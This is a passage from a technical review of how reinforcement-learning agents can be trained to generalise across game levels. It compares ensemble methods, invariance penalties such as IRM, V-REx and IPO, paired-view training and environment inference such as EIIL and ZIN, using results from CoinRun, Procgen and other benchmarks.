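The consensus policy discourages memorised tricks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a level in group 3 contains a shortcut of five blind running jumps. The head for group 3 has learned the shortcut and gives each jump a probability of 90%. The other nine heads have never trained on this level and give each jump 10%. The consensus probability is $(0.9+9\times0.1)/10=18\%$. Group 3's own policy would complete all five jumps in 59% of attempts, but the consensus policy would do so about once in 5,000. The agent therefore rarely gets the data that would reinforce the trick.

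Clipping probably contributes to this effect. The consensus policy rarely completes the shortcut. When it does, the exact importance weight for group 3 is $5^5=3{,}125$, which would make up for the rarity, but clipping reduces it to 2.

### Results on CoinRun

Bertran and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million frames, using 500 levels for every method except the one with unlimited levels. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, so a score of 8.23 means the agent reached it in about 82% of episodes. Weight decay penalises large network weights, and Cutout hides random patches of the image during training. The last column measures how much an agent's average choice of actions on new levels differs from that of the agent trained on unlimited levels.

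| Method | Training levels | New levels | Distance from unlimited-levels agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | 0.57 |
| Weight decay | 9.56 | 7.49 | 0.19 |
| Weight decay and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 9.54 | 8.23 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | – |

The ensemble closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the agent with unlimited levels. Weight decay alone can't explain this, since it barely changed the baseline's score on new levels. It did cut the distance in the last column by two thirds, so that distance is a poor predictor of performance. The ensemble's lead over Cutout is less certain, because it is only 0.24 and the reported uncertainty on each score is about 0.2.

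The ensemble still seems to memorise something, since it scored higher on the training levels than the agent with unlimited levels did. But it rushed less than the baseline on those levels, taking an average of 2.7 more steps to reach the coin. That is a little over half as many extra steps as the agent with unlimited levels took.

### Where the gain comes from

As a control, Bertran and colleagues trained a similar ensemble in which each group's own policy collected that group's data. It did worse on new levels than the ensemble trained on data collected by the consensus policy. Having several heads therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, and it matters which policy plays the training levels.

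With consensus data, the cosine similarity between the weights of different groups' policy heads was concentrated around 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The control had no such concentration. Bertran and colleagues conjecture that collecting data with the consensus policy keeps the groups' policies close to it. The weights of the value heads varied more than those of the policy heads in both ensembles, as expected if levels differ in value even where the best actions agree.

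The heads can be similar even if the agent is still memorising levels, because the shared network trains on all 500 of them. That network could recognise each level, retrieve the memorised action and pass on a simple signal such as "jump now", to which all ten heads would respond in the same way. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Bertran and colleagues' paper raised this problem, noting that the ensemble can limit specialisation in the policies but that the paper doesn't discuss specialisation in the shared representation. Weight decay on the shared network is the main safeguard against this. Another reviewer wanted tests on more games, since all the results come from CoinRun.

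### Why the ensemble is not IRM

The ensemble is related to an invariance penalty, but its loss has no term that grows when the groups' policies differ, and it doesn't require one policy to be optimal in every group. A closely related method does impose IRM's constraint. The two methods differ in what each head is trained to improve.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, also give each environment its own classifier and average them. They train each classifier to reduce the averaged classifier's loss in its own environment, whereas Bertran and colleagues train each head to improve its own policy. Ahuja and colleagues treat the training as a game between environments and look for an equilibrium, where changing only one environment's classifier cannot reduce the loss in that environment.

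They prove that the averages found at equilibrium are exactly the predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint, provided that adding or rescaling classifiers always gives another allowed classifier. The reason is simple. With $E$ environments, environment $e$ can turn the average into any classifier $\bar w$ by choosing

$$w^e=E\,\bar w-\sum_{q\ne e}w^q.$$

At equilibrium, the average must be optimal for every environment, because any environment for which it was not optimal would change it.

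Suppose the representation contains only the background, which by chance is right 83% of the time in one group and 77% in another. If each head is fitted to its own group, the heads settle at confidences of 83% and 77%, and their average still relies on the background, with 80% confidence. In Ahuja and colleagues' game, the first group's head keeps raising the average confidence towards 83% while the second's keeps lowering it towards 77%. The game has no equilibrium with this representation, so IRM would have to reject it.

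Sonar and colleagues use the same game with policies in place of classifiers. They state that the training domains must correspond to different interventions (deliberate changes to how the observations or dynamics arise) that don't affect the best actions. Changing every key from red to green qualifies, but assigning levels to groups at random does not, because it leaves the levels unchanged.

### A penalty on disagreement

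*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) adds an explicit penalty to policies trained on random sets of levels. Its method, LEEP, trains four complete networks on Procgen, so there is no shared representation that could store memorised solutions. Each network gets a sample of 200 levels drawn with replacement from the 200 training levels. A sample contains about 127 different levels on average, and two samples have about 80 in common, so the sets don't form a partition.

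Each policy $\pi_i$ plays its own levels and minimises

$$\mathcal L(\pi_i)=\mathcal L^{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\max}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\alpha$, set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. The combined policy $\pi_{\max}$ takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. Where the policies disagree, $\pi_{\max}$ spreads probability across the actions they favor. For example, if the only actions are jumping and waiting, and one policy gives jumping 90% while the other three give it 10%, $\pi_{\max}$ gives each action 50%.

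Ghosh and colleagues explain the idea with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map or peek through the windows. Peeking works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map works better in the training zoos because the robot can learn those maps perfectly, but it may misread a new one. Policies trained on different zoos will probably misread each other's maps, so a penalty on disagreement between them favours peeking.

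LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish, with five runs per game. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO did worse on new levels than a random policy, while LEEP did not. On Maze and Heist, Ghosh and colleagues tested an ensemble without the penalty. It beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, so the penalty contributed part of the gain. Replacing $\pi_{\max}$ with the plain average also lowered the score.

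Each policy collects its own data in both LEEP and Bertran and colleagues' control, but only LEEP penalizes disagreement between policies, which may explain why their results differ. The two papers suggest that policies trained on random groups need something to make them agree, whether shared data or an explicit penalty. This comparison is only suggestive because the papers use different games and agents.

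### What random groups can expose

Random groups can expose a shortcut that works in one group's levels and fails in another's. The clearest example is a memorised shortcut, which relies on a feature that identifies a particular level. If that feature occurs in only one group, IRM's constraint can't compare it across groups, but both ensembles still apply the other groups' policies to the level where it occurs.

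Accidental correlations are harder to correct. Suppose that 20 of 500 levels have a snowy theme and that the right first move is to jump in 14 of them, although it is a jump only half the time across the whole game. For any one such theme, chance alone produces 14 or more jumps about 6% of the time. If each of ten groups receives two snowy levels, about five groups will have two levels that start with a jump, four will have one, and one will have none. The groups' policies will then disagree about snow, but their average will still give jumping a probability of about 70%, the same as training on all 500 levels together. Averaging weakens a false pattern only when few groups have learned it, so correcting this error takes a method that responds to the disagreement between groups.

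Random groups can't reveal a feature that misleads equally often in every group. If $B$ is right about 80% of the time in each group, every head learns to use it, so the consensus policy keeps it and a disagreement penalty stays close to zero. This matters less on Procgen's own test levels, where $B$ is still right 80% of the time, than in a test with deliberately changed backgrounds, where random groups would not keep the policy from relying on $B$.

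### How many groups, and whether to redraw them

Increasing the number of groups further dilutes a memorised trick. In the blind-jump example, the consensus probability is 50% with two groups, 18% with ten and 12% with fifty, so about ten groups give most of the benefit.

Smaller groups are less representative, however. If a certain hazard appears in 2% of levels, a group of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none, compared with 13% for a group of 100. A head that has never trained on the hazard still counts fully in the consensus. Small groups are also easier to overfit, though this is less of a problem for single-layer heads on a shared network than for LEEP's complete networks. Ghosh and colleagues couldn't fit more than four LEEP policies into GPU memory without slowing training considerably. Neither paper reports how performance changes with the number of groups.

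Redrawing the groups during training affects penalties and ensembles differently. For IRMv1, a single random partition might separate the levels where $B$ is reliable from the rest while leaving $K$ evenly spread, and redrawing averages out these chance differences. Over many redraws, though, the average penalty is roughly the penalty for single-level environments divided by the number of levels per group, with the same ratio of noise to signal.

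Frequent redrawing would make an ensemble less useful, because every head would eventually train on every level and all of them could learn the same shortcuts. Ghosh and colleagues draw their samples once, before training starts, and neither they nor Bertran and colleagues test redrawing. Infrequent redrawing would at least give each head time to encounter levels that it hadn't recently trained on.

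## Environments defined by theme or another known attribute

A designer who knows something about the levels can group them so that the environments differ systematically, rather than only by chance as random groups do. The levels are usually grouped by a factor that should not affect the correct action. In a platform game, for example, all the snow levels could form one environment and all the desert levels another. The factor can also be physical, such as the friction in a door hinge.

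Sorting levels by theme relies on the designer's judgement that the theme is irrelevant, which the training loss does not check. The choice also limits what the penalty can detect. In the invented game, sorting by a theme that follows $u$ lets the penalty detect the background $B$ but not the sprite colour $K$.

### Whether the penalty detects the theme itself

Dividing levels by theme doesn't necessarily stop an agent from using the theme. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of snow and desert levels, and by chance the correct first move is a jump in 70% of the snow levels and 40% of the desert levels. A predictor that uses only the theme gives jumping a probability of 70% in snow and 40% in the desert, while one that ignores the theme gives it 55% everywhere.

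IRMv1 favours the predictor that uses the theme, whose penalty is zero because its confidence is right in each environment. The predictor that ignores the theme underrates jumping in snow and overrates it in the desert, so it receives a small penalty of $0.0018\lambda$. V-REx barely distinguishes the two, since the variance of the losses is about 0.001 for both. An adversarial environment classifier does discourage using the theme, because the theme identifies the environment.

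IRM fails when environments are defined by theme, as it does with single-level environments, because their supports don't overlap. Snow, for example, never occurs in the desert environment. Colored MNIST doesn't have this problem, because both colours occur in both environments and only how reliably colour predicts the label changes. Copying that design would mean putting snow and desert levels in both environments, in proportions that depend on the correct action, which requires knowing the correct actions in advance.

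When levels are divided by theme, IRM can still detect features that occur in every theme but don't predict the same thing in each. For example, dark ground might usually precede a pit in snow levels but not in desert levels.

### Keys, doors and distractors

Much of the work with hand-chosen environments dates from 2020 and 2021. The table shows how three papers drew the line.

| Work | Attribute | Training environments | Test |
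|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar and colleagues | Key colour | red, green | grey |
| Sonar and colleagues | Door friction | 0.0, 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Sonar and colleagues | Distractor matrix | 2 to 10 matrices | a new matrix |
| Zhang and colleagues | Background colour | two random colours | two others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Camera angle | two angles | a new angle |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scale of a spurious copy | 1×, 2× | 3× |
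| Li and colleagues | Background image | four images | two new images, then videos |

Sonar and colleagues trained agents on 48 small grids, half with red keys and half with green. Their method, Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO), gives each colour its own policy and updates the policies in turn, each to improve the return that the average of the policies earns on that colour. On 50 grids with grey keys, IPO earned an average reward of 0.85 over ten training runs, against 0.80 for PPO trained on both colours together. That difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The clearer benefit is that IPO's results varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.12 for PPO.

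Grey is an extreme test because the grid software gives the agent colours as integers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5. If a network's score for some action rises by 0.2 between red and green, and the trend is linear, the score rises by 1.0 between red and grey. A slight dependence on colour that does no harm in training can therefore have a large effect at test time.

IRM's constraint doesn't explain IPO's improvement on grey keys, which presumably comes from training separate policies that take turns. IPO passes the observation to the policies unchanged, because Sonar and colleagues found no benefit in also updating a representation. The agent can therefore see the key's colour, and a policy with one solution for red keys and another for green keys could be optimal in both environments. Both methods earned 0.94 on both training colours. A useful control would give each of the two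 policies 12 red and 12 green grids. If IPO kept its advantage, the colour label wouldn't be responsible for it.

The door experiment divides training doors into environments by a physical property that the agent can't see. A simulated robot with a hook for a hand trained on 32 doors, 24 in one environment and 8 in the other. IPO opened 99.0% of doors at a friction of 1.1 and 81.0% at 1.5, compared with 96.6% and 78.2% for PPO. These gaps are small relative to the variation across the five runs, which reached a standard deviation of almost 14 points at the highest friction.

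The two methods also led to different ways of opening the door. Agents trained with IPO hooked the handle in all five runs. Agents trained with PPO used the outside of the hook in three runs, hooked the handle in one and mixed the two techniques in another. Using the outside of the hook works well enough on doors with little friction but is less reliable on stiffer ones. Friction is therefore irrelevant only to an agent that has learned to hook the handle, so it is a less clear-cut choice of attribute than key colour.

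The distractor experiment is simple enough to analyse exactly. The system has 20 state variables, and the agent chooses 20 control values as a linear function of what it observes. The observation contains the full state and 1,000 distractors, each a mixture of the same 20 variables. Each environment has its own matrix that sets the mixture. The table gives the average cost on a new matrix, where lower is better and the best possible cost is 32.1.

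| Method | 2 environments | 5 environments | 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Gradient descent, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |

More environments clearly help every method, but even ten aren't enough for IRM's constraint to rule out the distractors. This follows from counting equations, a derivation that isn't in the paper. A policy that uses the distractors can be optimal in every training environment if their combined effect on the action is the same in each. For each control value, that condition gives 20 equations per environment, or 200 for ten environments. There are 1,020 weights to adjust, so many such policies exist, and ruling them out would take 51 environments.

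Any of these policies also achieves the lowest possible total cost in training, so the constraint has no advantage over ordinary training in this problem. IPO's cost must be lower because its training approaches a better one of the many solutions. That would also explain why the two-layer policy, which has no invariance constraint, did better than ordinary gradient descent. With two environments and only 100 distractors, the two-layer policy's cost was 50.9, lower than IPO's 56.5. IPO also used half the learning rate of the other two methods, which could have contributed to the difference.

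### The same task with a different appearance

Zhang and colleagues model the environments as a block MDP, in which every environment has the same hidden states, the same rules for moving between them and the same rewards. Only the images differ, and each image contains enough information to determine the hidden state. For part of their theory, they also assume that each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

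Their method, called MISA, separates what the environments share from what is specific to each. One encoder, $\phi$, extracts the shared features, and a second encoder in each environment extracts the rest. The method minimises

$$J=J_D+\alpha_R J_R-\alpha_C H(C(\phi)).$$

$J_D$ is the error in predicting the next observation from both sets of features, and $J_R$ is the error in predicting the reward from the shared features alone. $C$ is a classifier that predicts the environment from the shared features, and $H$ is the uncertainty of its prediction. The weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ set the importance of predicting the reward and of hiding the environment from the classifier, respectively.

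Zhang and colleagues trained MISA on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, with two background colours and tested it with two others. MISA predicted the next observation better than a model trained on the pooled data. With only one training environment, it couldn't separate the background from the parts of the image that affect movement. IRM improved very slowly and was "very brittle to tune in practice".

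In the camera experiment, the agent learned to imitate recorded actions from two camera angles. Its error on a new angle grew more slowly with MISA than with the non-invariant methods, but this time IRM did better than MISA after a lot of tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IRM benefited from the fixed dataset, since the data in its other tests changed during training. The result supports the earlier argument that a changing policy undermines the penalty, though the experiments also differ in the task and in what the network predicts.

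In the third experiment, the agent controlled a pole on a cart from a list of numbers instead of images. Zhang and colleagues added slight noise to the true state and included a noise-free copy of it, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test time. MISA had a much smaller generalisation gap than IRM or ordinary training on the pooled data. The agent also received a number identifying the environment, so under IRM it could learn to divide the copy by the right multiplier and recover the exact state in both training environments. The copy would then satisfy IRM's constraint, even though the agent could not know what to divide by at test time.

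Li and colleagues used an adversarial classifier without reconstructing the image. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, each with four still backgrounds. Because early signals from the classifier are noisy, they increased the strength of the adversarial signal gradually, to 46% of full strength after 100,000 steps and 99% after 500,000. On two new backgrounds, the method beat Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, in all four tasks.

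They then replaced the still backgrounds with videos, without training the agents further. On Cheetah Run, SAC lost 74.1% of its training performance in the test environment whose features were furthest from those seen in training. The adversarial agent lost 23.5% in its own furthest environment. The two figures may come from different videos, and the results average only three runs.

An adversarial classifier suits this task well because the cheetah has the same body and moves in the same way against every background. If the agent performs equally well on all four backgrounds, the cheetah's posture doesn't reveal which one it is on, so the encoder can keep the posture and discard the background. The classifier suits levels sorted by theme less well, because their layouts differ too and the encoder has to blur useful distinctions, as it does when each level is its own environment. Suppose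 60% of steps in the snow levels involve pits, but only 30% of those in the desert levels do. For the classifier to be unable to tell the themes apart, at least 30% of the snow steps would have to involve pits but share their features with desert steps that don't.

In *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, Roy and Konidaris (2020) raise this objection to an older method that brings features closer together without matching the underlying states. They also criticise MISA for reconstructing images, because small objects contribute little to the total error. A 6-by-6-pixel character covers less than 1% of a Procgen image.

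### Showing the same state in two styles

Showing the agent the same state in two styles avoids the problem of unequal layouts. *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions* (Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues, 2022) does this at every training step. Its method, DIQL, renders one hidden state as two images, $o^1_t$ and $o^2_t$. The agent takes one action, $a_t$, and receives one reward, $r_t$, and then DIQL renders the next state in both styles.

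Let $L_Q(o,a,r,o')$ be the squared temporal-difference error when the agent sees $o$ before the action and $o'$ after it. The first term in the training loss adds up the errors within each style:

$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}}=L_Q(o^1_t,a_t,r_t,o^1_{t+1})+L_Q(o^2_t,a_t,r_t,o^2_{t+1}).$$

The next term switches style between the two observations:

$$L_{\mathrm{DT}}=L_Q(o^1_t,a_t,r_t,o^2_{t+1})+L_Q(o^2_t,a_t,r_t,o^1_{t+1}).$$

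DIQL then adds the variance of all four errors, as in V-REx, and minimises the average of

$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}}+L_{\mathrm{DT}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{Var}}.$$

Suppose a step has zero reward and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent values the current state at 9.9 and the next one at 10 in the first style, but at 7.92 and 8 in the second. The values are consistent within each style, so $L_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is zero even though the two styles disagree by almost 2. Switching styles between the two states produces two squared errors of 3.92, so the extra terms $L_{\mathrm{DT}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{Var}}$ are 7.84 and 3.84. This disagreement would disappear if the agent learned the values perfectly, but it can occur while the agent is still learning.

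Pairing also removes much of the sampling noise that makes single levels hard to use. If an agent's values ignore the style, all four errors are identical and their variance is zero, even for a single step. If the errors in the two styles have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them is as precise as it would be with ten times as many unpaired steps. IRMv1 wouldn't benefit in the same way, because it squares each environment's gradient separately, and two identical views would produce the same noisy gradient twice.

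In their experiments, Dupuis and colleagues paired a clean image with one containing distractions to save computation and reduce variance in the data. The distractions included colour changes on the robot's body, a video in the background and a moving camera. The tests covered six control tasks, with four training runs each, and used five levels of distraction, from none to "hard".

Plain averaging over the two views scored higher than SAC on clean images but lower on every distracted test, even though SAC was trained on only one distracted image per step. Dupuis and colleagues think the network used most of its capacity on the clean images because they were easier to learn from. DIQL did better than both methods on all the distracted tests and about 30% better than the baseline overall, though its score on clean images fell.

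The comparison with plain averaging tests the style-switching terms and the variance penalty together. When Dupuis and colleagues varied $\beta$ separately, the scores also changed, and the best value differed between tasks, so a user would have to tune $\beta$ for each game.

DIQL's results also show that the designer's choice of which factors to vary matters. One version trained with changing colours and backgrounds but a fixed camera. Its score fell by more than half when the test added camera movement at the same level of distraction. Some of that drop may occur because the test is harder for any agent, but the result suggests that learning to ignore the background doesn't teach an agent to cope with a moving camera.

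Pairing ensures that both environments contain the same states, but one view may still be harder to interpret than the other. Dupuis and colleagues argue that equalising the losses reveals the true causes of value. Their argument requires both views to have the same irreducible error, which they infer from using one network of fixed capacity. But irreducible error depends on the information in the image, and a moving camera could hide information that a clean view shows. Two rendered themes with equally visible objects would meet the requirement better than a clean and a distracted view.

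### Newer methods and tests

Recent methods often create the second view by altering an image the game has already drawn. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun and Tu, 2025) penalises differences between the agent's action probabilities for an original image and a perturbed one. This can detect a disagreement between views even when their losses are equal. For instance, if an agent overestimates a value by 1 in one view and underestimates it by 1 in the other, both squared errors are 1 and their variance is zero, although the two predictions differ by 2.

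*VIGOR* (2026) also trains on clean images. It applies weak and strong alterations to them and requires the agent's internal predictions of what happens next to agree across the altered versions. Invariant methods that learn a model of the game, by contrast, typically need distractions in the training images or adaptation at test time.

These methods don't need theme labels, but someone still has to choose which alterations leave the correct action unchanged. Dupuis and colleagues warn that stretching an image or covering part of it can destroy information about distances that an agent needs for control. Redrawing the scene from the game's internal state avoids this risk as long as only the artwork changes.

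In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), the designer names a parameter, such as rotation or style, and an algorithm adjusts how often each value appears in training. If the designer names only rotation, the algorithm can't find a problem caused by style.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky et al., 2026) provides some evidence about which attributes are worth using to divide levels. It introduces a platform game whose visual attributes can be changed one at a time without affecting movement or rewards. Changes to the background, colours and lighting often caused a PPO agent to fail, while changes to the character's appearance did relatively little harm. In some cases, the agent kept moving forward but no longer completed the task. For a similar game, sorting levels by background would therefore be a better first choice than sorting them by the character's appearance.

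They did not test invariance penalties, but their game would suit a direct comparison of partitions. One could keep the images, agent and penalty fixed and group the data by background, by lighting or at random. Their standard agent trains at about 52,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so a run of 25 million steps would take about eight minutes.

### When the theme is more than decoration

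Themes may differ in their mix of layouts or difficulties. If the snow levels are harder on average than the desert levels, V-REx penalises even an agent that treats both themes alike, as with open and cluttered levels.

Comparing easy snow levels with easy desert levels, and hard with hard, keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for effects of theme, but it can leave very few independent levels to compare. If only 40 of 200 training levels are set in snow and 30 of those are hard, the comparison of easy levels relies on ten snow levels. Paired rendering would avoid this problem by showing all 200 layouts in both themes.

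The problem is more serious when the theme carries information that the agent needs. Suppose snow is slippery, so the agent must brake early in snow and late in the desert. With equal numbers of snow and desert levels, an agent that can see the theme could brake correctly every time, while one that can't would be right only half the time. An adversarial classifier trains the encoder to remove the theme, which makes the agent worse. IRM does no harm here because it doesn't penalise an agent that uses the theme, but only because it can't detect reliance on the theme at all, which is also why it failed to penalise the predictor that used the theme to guess the first move.

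Sometimes the agent needs to know how two attributes relate, but not what each one is. If a red key opens only a red lock and a green key only a green one, removing all colour makes the puzzle harder or even impossible. However, the agent does not need to know which colour it is looking at if its features record whether the key and the lock match. Sorting levels by colour and penalising features that reveal the colour would therefore be reasonable, as long as the encoder can learn to represent the match.

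Designers can check for some of these problems before training. Under the exact condition given by Cherepanov and colleagues, changing the visual attribute must leave the reward and the probabilities of the next state unchanged for any state and action. In a deterministic game, designers can replay the same actions from the same start under each theme. If the character's position or reward differs, the theme affects more than appearance. The replay can't show whether a theme hides an obstacle by colouring it like the ground, so someone should also look at the images.

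### Themes in Procgen

Procgen doesn't appear to report which theme a level uses. The change log on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages, mentions that the game returns the level's seed and whether the agent completed the level, but it doesn't mention a theme label.

Several options do control the artwork. The documentation of EnvPool, a library for running many games in parallel, lists the relevant ones and their default settings:

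- `restrict_themes` is off by default. When it is on, games that normally choose from several themes use only one. This removes variation between themes but doesn't sort the levels by theme.
- `use_backgrounds` is on by default. Turning it off replaces the artwork behind the level with plain black.
- `use_monochrome_assets` is off by default. Turning it on replaces the drawn objects with plain rectangles, each in a single colour.

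With these options, one could run the same seeds with and without backgrounds and treat the two versions as environments, similar to the clean and distracted views in DIQL. One would first have to confirm that each seed gives the same layout in both versions, because a setting that changes how many random numbers the generator draws could also change the layout.

The change log also describes functions for saving and restoring the state of a game. Saving a state in one copy of the game and restoring it in another with different artwork might produce paired images at every step, but only if restoring the state didn't also restore the original artwork.

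Roy and Konidaris modified Procgen instead. In the original games, both the layout and the artwork change between levels, so they made versions in which only the artwork changes. They trained an agent in one visual style and gave it unlabelled images from another, using an adversarial loss to make the features from the two styles similar. In the second style, their agent beat three other methods in 14 of the 16 easy games and 12 of the 16 hard ones. It did worse than PPO in the hard version of Maze, where the styles differ little and the main difficulty is finding a route.

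These results show that matching features can help on Procgen when the styles differ and the task stays the same. The agent had images of the test style during training, so the results don't show how well a theme partition would generalise to an unseen style. They are also weak evidence about the standard Procgen test, where themes come from the same distribution as in the training levels. To sort the original levels by theme, researchers would have to either change the code to record the theme, label the levels by eye, or cluster them by appearance.

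## Environments inferred by an algorithm

An algorithm can partition levels into environments by clustering them by appearance, for example by grouping levels whose first screens have similar colours. The term "environment inference" also covers searching for the partition under which a given predictor most violates invariance. Both methods produce inferred environments, meaning environments assigned by an algorithm and not by a known label, but the partitions can be very different.

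Clustering by appearance avoids labelling themes by hand but has the same weakness as hand-made labels. If all the snow levels are in one cluster, IRM can't compare what snow predicts in different environments. Clustering also doesn't use the target. In the invented game, the background $B$ points left half the time in every level, so clustering levels by how often each background occurs can't separate those where $B$ is reliable from those where it isn't. A search for violations can separate them, because it compares a predictor's output with the correct action.

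### EIIL step by step

The best-known search of this kind is EIIL, the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data in the ordinary way.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 gradient as large as possible.
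3. Fix the resulting environments and train a new model from scratch with an invariance penalty.

The second step maximises

$$C^{\mathrm{EI}}(\tilde\Phi,q)=\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\tilde R^e(w\circ\tilde\Phi,q)\big\rVert,\qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi,q)=\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no assignments means that ordinary gradient ascent can do the search. The experiments use two environments, so there is one number to adjust per example.

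When there are two labels and the reference model's confidence fits the pooled data, the search should end in the split described earlier for $B$, which puts all correct predictions in one environment and all mistakes in the other. A shortcut version of EIIL produced exactly this split on a dataset of 269,038 online comments.

On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with handmade environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. EIIL's lead over IRM is about as large as the variation between runs, so the result is evidence that inferred environments can match handmade ones, but weaker evidence that they are better.

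EIIL depends heavily on the reference model. When more than 20% of the labels were random, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the reference model learned colour and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With 10% to 20% random labels, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. A hand-coded reference model that used only colour worked well at every noise level.

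Results are less consistent on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the original experiments, EIIL raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%. Those experiments used a reference model that wasn't fully trained, possibly because networks learn backgrounds before they learn birds. But when Huang, Liao and colleagues ran EIIL on the same data in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), it scored 68.6% on waterbirds over land, while ordinary training scored 72.8%.

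They also found that using validation data from the training distribution to choose a reference model can lead to the wrong choice. EIIL scored 95.8% on validation data with a reference trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100 steps, but the two versions performed very differently on the test data.

### When the search splits on the causal feature

EIIL penalizes the right feature when its reference model relies on that feature. For example, an agent in the invented game might use only the layout, be right in 95% of steps and be 95% confident. The search puts the steps the agent got right in one environment and the steps it got wrong in another, so the layout always points to the correct action in the first and never in the second. The IRMv1 penalty on this agent is then about $7.8\lambda$.

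If the background's errors are independent of the layout's, $B$ still agrees with the correct action 80% of the time in both environments and incurs no penalty. The third step would therefore train an agent to ignore the layout and follow the background. The same failure occurs on Colored MNIST when few labels are random.

### Two worlds with the same data

*ZIN* proves that a better search can't solve this problem in general. The argument has four premises:

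1. The learner sees only inputs and labels, pooled from several environments.
2. The features worth keeping are the direct causes of the label, so identifying them requires knowing how the data arose.
3. The spurious features are also related to the label.
4. For any such pooled data, some other process would produce exactly the same distribution but with at least one of the spurious features among the causes.

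An algorithm given only the pooled data can't determine which of the two processes produced them. It must select the same features in both cases, so its selection is wrong in at least one. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both processes produce the same pooled distribution.

A small example has a label, a shape and a colour, each with two values. The pooled data look like this:

| What matches the label | Share of examples |
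|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In the first world, shape causes the label and matches it 75% of the time. Colour is an effect of the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second world, colour is the cause and matches the label 85% of the time, while shape is an effect and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Mixing the two environments equally gives the table above in both worlds.

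The experiments in *ZIN* built an image dataset for each world. The table below gives test accuracy when the spurious feature was misleading.

| Method | Shape is the cause | Colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the causal feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL works in the first world because it assumes that whatever ordinary training relies on is spurious. In the second world that assumption is false, and EIIL does far worse than ordinary training. IRM works in both worlds because the environment labels provide information that the pooled data lack.

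The first premise is stricter than a game requires. Each step comes with a seed and a position in an episode, and the designer may also know more about how the generator built the level.

### Auxiliary variables and their conditions

The remedy in *ZIN* is to divide the data using an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone collected an example. A function $\rho$ assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone. The method trains the partition and the model together:

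$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ \mathcal R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the loss on all the data, and $\mathcal R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ weights each example by how strongly $\rho$ assigns it to environment $k$. All environments share the classifier $\omega$, while $\omega_k$ is used only for environment $k$. The bracket measures how much lower the loss on environment $k$ would be with its own classifier. Training adjusts the partition to increase this difference and the features to reduce it.

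Two conditions determine whether $Z$ is suitable. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the target that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ is the set of invariant features, and $X_s^k$ is any one spurious feature.

- No partition based on $Z$ may add information about the target once the invariant features are known: $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
- For each spurious feature, some partition based on $Z$ must add information: $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for some $\rho$ and some $C>0$.

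In the invented game, $Z=u$ meets the second condition for $B$ but not for the sprite colour $K$, so the method needs $v$ as well.

EIIL violates the first condition because it assigns each example to an environment separately and can use the label to do so. Anyone who knows that a step is in the environment of mistakes can infer the correct action from the layout with certainty.

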